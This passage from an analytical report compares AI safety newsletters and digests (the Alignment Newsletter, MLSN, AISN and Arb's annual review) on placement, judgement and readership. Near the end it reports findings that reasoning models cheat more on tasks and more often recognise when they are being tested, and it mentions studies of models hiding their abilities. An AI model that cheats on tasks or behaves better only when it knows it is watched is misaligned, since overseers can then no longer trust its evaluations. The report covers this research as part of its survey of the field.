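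Both scores are correct. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with rivals because it doesn't depend on tools built by one company, while the 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with its maker's own tools. OpenAI's claim that the model saturates the benchmark is true only with those tools. The gap of 37 percentage points suggests that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from poor handling of earlier information, rather than an inability to work out what the environments required.

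A digest writer could mislead readers without making a factual error. Giving only the 99.9% score would make Astra look almost perfect under any conditions. If an item gave only 62.7%, OpenAI's claim would look false, and a reader who saw the two items a week apart might think the model had improved. Giving both scores and explaining the harness in a sentence or two would prevent this. ARC Prize also said it wasn't claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, which is worth including because readers could draw that conclusion from the benchmark's name.

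The Center for AI Safety made the launch the second story in issue 81 of AISN, on 15 September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and the public attention it brought to AI risk. AISN's writers don't always rank product launches below other news. Two months earlier, they had led issue 77 with new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. In the subtitle of issue 81, the writers say only that OpenAI has released Astra, so the subtitle doesn't show which score they gave or whether they explained it.

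News about a product can also require as much critical synthesis as a research paper. Astra's two scores, for example, need the kind of comparison that Shah made between findings about training budgets.

### The five questions applied

The table applies the questions drawn from the Alignment Newsletter to each treatment. It leaves out the digests that didn't select the disempowerment study. A dash means AISN's title and subtitle don't answer the question.

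| Treatment | Where is it placed? | Does it explain the method? | Does it give a marked judgement? | Does it connect new work to old? | Can readers search and correct the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA in MLSN 1 | First item on monitoring | Barely | No, the conclusion is part of the summary | One link to a related report | Archive by date; comments on the forum copy |
| TruthfulQA in AN 165 | Lead story | Yes, including the control experiment | Yes, under Shah's name | Not to earlier papers | Public spreadsheet; comments on the forum copy |
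| Disempowerment in MLSN 19 | Last of four summaries | No | Partly, under "Why This Matters" | No | Archive by date; comments on the forum copy |
| Disempowerment in *AI #153* | 26th of 27 sections | Only the definitions | Yes, in Mowshowitz's comments between quotations | Yes, in two sentences | Link to the section; comments on the forum copy |
| GPT-6 Astra in AISN 81 | Second story | – | – | – | Archive by date |

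## Why digests turned to news and policy, and whether it was a loss

The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) led with policy from its third issue, while the digests that explained and judged papers either stopped or, like the ML Safety Newsletter (MLSN), published nothing for months at a time. No digest simply dropped research for news, but a subscriber who read whatever still arrived would have seen more news and less assessment of research after 2022. Events in companies and governments, a wider audience, the growth of research and the publishers' aims could each help explain this. None of the publishers seems to have given its reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

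### Companies and governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two years, Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes and the EU had opened its AI Office. None of these bodies existed when Shah sent the last issue of the Alignment Newsletter (AN). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an EA Forum post by Stephen McAleese, estimates that about 85 people at the three bodies work on policy and other non-technical aspects of AI safety.

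Companies also began to publish safety research as part of product launches. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its 60-page system cards. A digest that ignored launches would miss that work.

Other important facts are about what companies do and don't appear in papers. According to *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial accompanying Arb's review, outside testers sometimes get only a week with a model before its release. Google seems to have released Gemini 2.5 without any prior testing by METR, Apollo Research or the British and American government institutes.

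This is good evidence that news deserved more space. It can't explain why the Alignment Newsletter ended, because Shah sent his last issue four months before ChatGPT came out. It also doesn't justify evaluating claims less carefully, since a company's claims need checking as much as a researcher's.

### A wider audience

McAleese measures the field in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. "Non-technical" work includes policy, governance and advocacy. This report calculates the last column of the table from the founding dates in his lists.

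| Type of work | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Share of 2025 staff at organisations founded since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 40% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 40% |

By these estimates, non-technical staff grew from a quarter of the field to almost half in three years. People who work on policy want to read about laws and companies, so this growth would be a strong reason to publish more of that news.

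The fivefold rise is probably exaggerated, though. New organisations account for the same share of staff in both rows. The older non-technical organisations have about 294 staff today, so either they nearly tripled after 2022 or the 2022 estimate missed many of them. An undercount is more likely, because the older technical organisations have only about 20% more staff than the 2022 estimate. McAleese's trend lines give yearly growth of about 30% for non-technical staff and 21% for technical staff, a much smaller difference.

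Readers of the post also questioned the counts. A researcher at CHAI, where Shah had worked, noted that McAleese had counted employees of AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do similar work elsewhere. He put CHAI's technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had counted 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the figure of 25 for that centre was too high, because only perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most serious risks from AI. The errors run in both directions, and it is unclear how far they cancel out.

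More people are also trying to enter the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. This complicates the explanation, because aspiring researchers need papers explained and judged. A wider audience is a good reason to start newsletters like AISN, but also to have more digests like AN.

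### More research than one person can judge

Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb attributes the increase partly to searching harder, and estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's figure for technical staff. The 800 links, about 15 a week, were selected from more than 3,000 candidates. The Guardrail's software counts hundreds of papers in a typical week.

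The number of papers helps to explain why no later digest matched the Alignment Newsletter's range, but it doesn't by itself explain the turn to news and policy. Shah had already found the field too large to cover in 2019, before that turn, and a writer with too many papers can choose fewer, as Gasteiger did with his monthly selection.

Growth also makes judgement harder. The people at Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the subjects. A digest writer who covers the whole field today is in a similar position. Identifying a weakness in a paper usually takes longer than reporting its result, so a writer short of time will tend to report only the result.

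### What publishers pay for

The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy, and McAleese guesses that it has five people on each. A newsletter that the public can read helps with advocacy much more than MLSN does, which could explain why the Center kept AISN going through 2024 while MLSN nearly stopped. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since neither newsletter seems to have a public budget and the Center also raises money for research. Arb lists a $289,000 grant to the Center from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in an entry on the values of AI models.

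Funding for reviewing research exists. Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded Arb's review, and Pope had two funders when he restarted his roundups, though he then published only one. Shah attributed the long gap before AN's last issues to tiredness and lack of time, not money. Finding someone who wants to read and judge other people's papers every week for years may be harder than finding a funder. News writers are easier to hire because the job requires less knowledge of the research.

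### Readers, votes and comments

Neither AISN nor MLSN seems to have a public subscriber count, so their numbers can't be compared with AN's 2,600. Forum scores are available for some issues. The table covers one month on each of two forums, plus the next AISN issue in April. It omits Mowshowitz because no scores for his posts from those months turned up.

| Issue | Forum | Posted | Points | Comments |
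|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLSN 10 | EA Forum | September 2023 | 7 | 0 |
| AISN 21 | EA Forum | September 2023 | 13 | 0 |
| AISN 22 | EA Forum | September 2023 | 15 | 1 |
| MLSN 19 | LessWrong | March 2026 | 6 | 0 |
| AISN 69 | LessWrong | March 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| AISN 70 | LessWrong | March 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| AISN 71 | LessWrong | April 2026 | 6 | 0 |

The LessWrong scores come from Blair's profile, and the EA Forum scores come from Dan H's list of posts. AISN scored slightly higher than MLSN in both months, but a gap of a few points means little because both forums give more weight to the votes of established users, so one enthusiastic reader can add several points.

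Scores on the forum copies understate how many people read the newsletters. Most subscribers read each issue in their email and have no reason to open the forum copy. Only people with a forum account can vote, and many of AISN's intended readers will never have heard of LessWrong. Most of the copies also link to the newsletter's own site, so forum users who follow the link leave the page where they could vote. Most issues of AN also have no comments on the Alignment Forum, although hundreds of people opened each one.

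The AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) gets more response on its own site, where the archive shows a number beside each issue that appears to be its count of likes. The 12 issues from June to November 2026 average about 35. The four that led with security incidents average 45, and the other eight average 29. The issue on the US midterm elections has the lowest number, 16. None of the 12 led with research, so it's unclear from these numbers whether readers would have welcomed it.

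Forum scores are a better guide to what people there want to discuss. Issue 17 of MLSN appeared on LessWrong on 19 November 2025 and got 5 points and no comments. The next day, Blair published a post of her own on Google's Gemini 3, which she called "Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated". It got 178 points and 42 comments. A new finding is likely to attract more attention than a summary of other people's findings. But a writer who wants informed readers to respond will notice the difference, as Pope probably did when his essays did much better than his roundups.

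### How researchers keep up

The most relevant survey opened in March 2022, during the long gap before AN's last two issues. A group planning software for alignment researchers asked them how they worked and reported the answers in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*. Only 22 people responded, and not all answered every question. People interested in new tools were probably more likely to take part, and the group used GPT-3 to help summarise the longer answers. The results are therefore best read as individual accounts.

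Respondents felt there were too many papers and posts to read. One wanted relevant information to surface at the right time and curated information to be searchable, which nearly describes Shah's spreadsheet. Another wanted help checking whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name, and thought this would save a lot of time. A digest writer who reads widely can sometimes do this, because it requires recognising an idea rather than matching words.

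They also valued conversation, although it took up little of their time. One respondent spent perhaps 10% of the time reading and 5% talking to knowledgeable people, and called the talking very important. Another spent less than 2% of the time discussing ideas and found it the most valuable activity, but lacked the contacts to do more. When the group described possible tools, many respondents strongly agreed that it would help to have an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers comment on drafts. They wanted summaries too, but feedback on their own work, which no digest provides, seems to have mattered at least as much.

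One respondent skipped most posts on the Alignment Forum and followed only a few people whose work seemed to address the core of the problem. Someone who reads this way may not miss the Alignment Newsletter much.

No newer survey of researchers' reading habits has turned up. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers was larger, with 124 participants, but *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes it as a study of the community's psychological and intellectual make-up. So it is unclear how many researchers still rely on digests now that a language model can summarise any paper on request.

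### The case that something was lost

A weak claim can last longer than it should when outsiders don't regularly assess it. Arb's team looked for criticism of each research area through citation lists, links between forum posts and manual searches, and concluded that technical critiques are "somewhat rare", though it admits it probably missed many. Still, if people who spend weeks looking for criticism find little, an ordinary reader will find less. Someone who reads papers every week for a digest routinely produces short criticisms of them.

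Peer review is too slow to be a good substitute for quick judgement. Transformer argues that universities are not set up for the pace of AI research, where experiments take far less time than in sciences such as biology. By the time a journal or conference has reviewed a paper, other researchers may have built on it and companies may have replaced the models it tested.

Researchers can also miss earlier work because different groups use different terms. Arb found that some academics write about "steerability" where others write about "alignment", so a search for one term misses papers that use the other. The respondent who worried in 2022 about repeating other people's ideas had the same problem. In AN, Shah covered both academic papers and forum posts, and could tell readers when two groups were working on the same thing.

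These are good reasons to expect a loss, but nobody has measured one, for example by comparing how quickly researchers corrected weak claims before and after July 2022. Shah also kept his strongest criticism out of the public newsletter, so AN's readers would still have missed many weak claims. The newsletter more reliably gave them context, such as an earlier conflicting result.

### Judgement in other places

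Much of the evaluation that digests used to provide now happens in comment threads. McAleese, for example, did not at first explain how he had collected the data for his post. When the CHAI researcher asked, he replied that he had found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, and had then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. Readers who saw this reply could judge his estimates much better than readers of a digest item that repeated only the totals could.

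Researchers also publish their own assessments. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* appeared in March 2026 on Windows On Theory, the blog of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI. It presents his intuitions about the whole field. He thinks more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He counts resistance to deliberate attacks among the unsolved problems. *AI in 2025* likewise argues that models themselves have become little more robust, and credits most practical improvement to separate safeguards around them. This agreement between an insider and an outsider is useful, but readers have to find both posts and notice it themselves.

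Governments have also created another review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. Unlike AISN, which openly supports binding rules, the report doesn't endorse any particular policy. A report on this scale can establish what most experts accept, but readers are less likely to learn from it that last month's widely shared paper has a weak control experiment.

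### Does the annual review judge?

The *Shallow review* is the best candidate for a successor to AN, because it aims to cover all technical research on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. The third and latest edition, which Arb calls "a list of lists", covers December 2024 to November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas.

A typical entry describes an agenda in a sentence or two, then explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk. It estimates how many people work on the agenda, names some of them and lists recent papers. It also labels the agenda by how hard alignment would have to be for the work to address the right problem. These labels are a mild form of judgement, as is the "Graveyard", a short list of efforts that have ended.

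Arb doesn't assess the individual papers. It lists little more than their titles and authors under each agenda, which has the same drawback as MLSN's early one-line items. One list of 34 papers and posts, on tests of what models can do, repeats two entries.

Many entries also have a line for critiques. All 12 entries on evaluations have one, but nine of these list only the titles of papers or posts. Two explain the objection in a sentence or two, and one gives it in a few words. The fullest, on tests of whether models hide their abilities, has two sentences on the complaint that researchers use contrived scenarios and mistake a model's playing along with a drama for real concealment. A reader who knew only the papers on such tests would learn something important from it.

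A reader can learn of a dispute from a paper's title alone. In 2024, AISN presented "unlearning" as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Arb's entry on the subject points to a later paper whose title calls existing evaluations of unlearning inconclusive. Some of the 18 works that Arb lists there also have critical titles, such as "Unlearning Isn't Deletion". Arb doesn't weigh these works against the ones that propose new methods.

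Arb is most critical in its entry on "iterative alignment", the usual practice of repeatedly training a model towards better outputs. The entry lists about ten assumptions behind the approach, which readers can judge for themselves. One is that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and another is that training a model to do what people want also stops it doing what they don't want.

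The list has errors that make its critiques less reliable. A commenter from AE Studio reported that Arb had given invented titles to three of the company's works, although the links were correct. The critique listed beside them didn't exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb had used language models for filtering, sorting and formatting, and had asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best, but these errors still got through. Arb also names different lead authors in two entries for the same paper on "inoculation prompting", which means asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards.

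Most of the judging is in the editorial, which outgrew the review and became a separate post. *AI in 2025* labels the editorial "subjective impressions", so readers know whose views they are getting, as they did under the heading "Rohin's opinion".

One passage considers whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are safer than older ones. Their written reasoning makes them easier to monitor, and the best of them follow instructions better and refuse more malicious requests. But they also cheat more on tasks and recognise more often that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, misbehaviour in artificial test scenarios rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Good test results may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test. The author concludes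 that the newer models misbehave less often but could do more harm when they do, and that evidence about both points has become less trustworthy.

This is critical synthesis as good as most of what appeared in AN. It also found readers, with 248 points on LessWrong. Its main disadvantage is that corrections come late. The editorial came out in December 2025, so anyone who had accepted the early claims about reasoning models could have waited most of a year for this correction, and a mistaken claim from January 2026 would go uncorrected for almost as long, until the next edition. The post also has about 300 links, and many papers get only a clause.

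Established researchers can make up for the delay by talking to colleagues and reading comment threads. Students and people in other fields have fewer ways to do so, and they probably lost the most when the Alignment Newsletter ended.

The annual review also depends on the digests it might replace. Arb took links from Gasteiger, Paleka and Mowshowitz, among other sources, because automated searches missed a lot. Gasteiger's digest has since gone quiet and Paleka now mostly writes essays, so a 2026 edition would have less to draw on. A team member wrote under the 2025 review that they were thinking of updating it continuously instead of once a year. That would remove the delay, but somebody would have to read and sort new papers all year, as Shah did.
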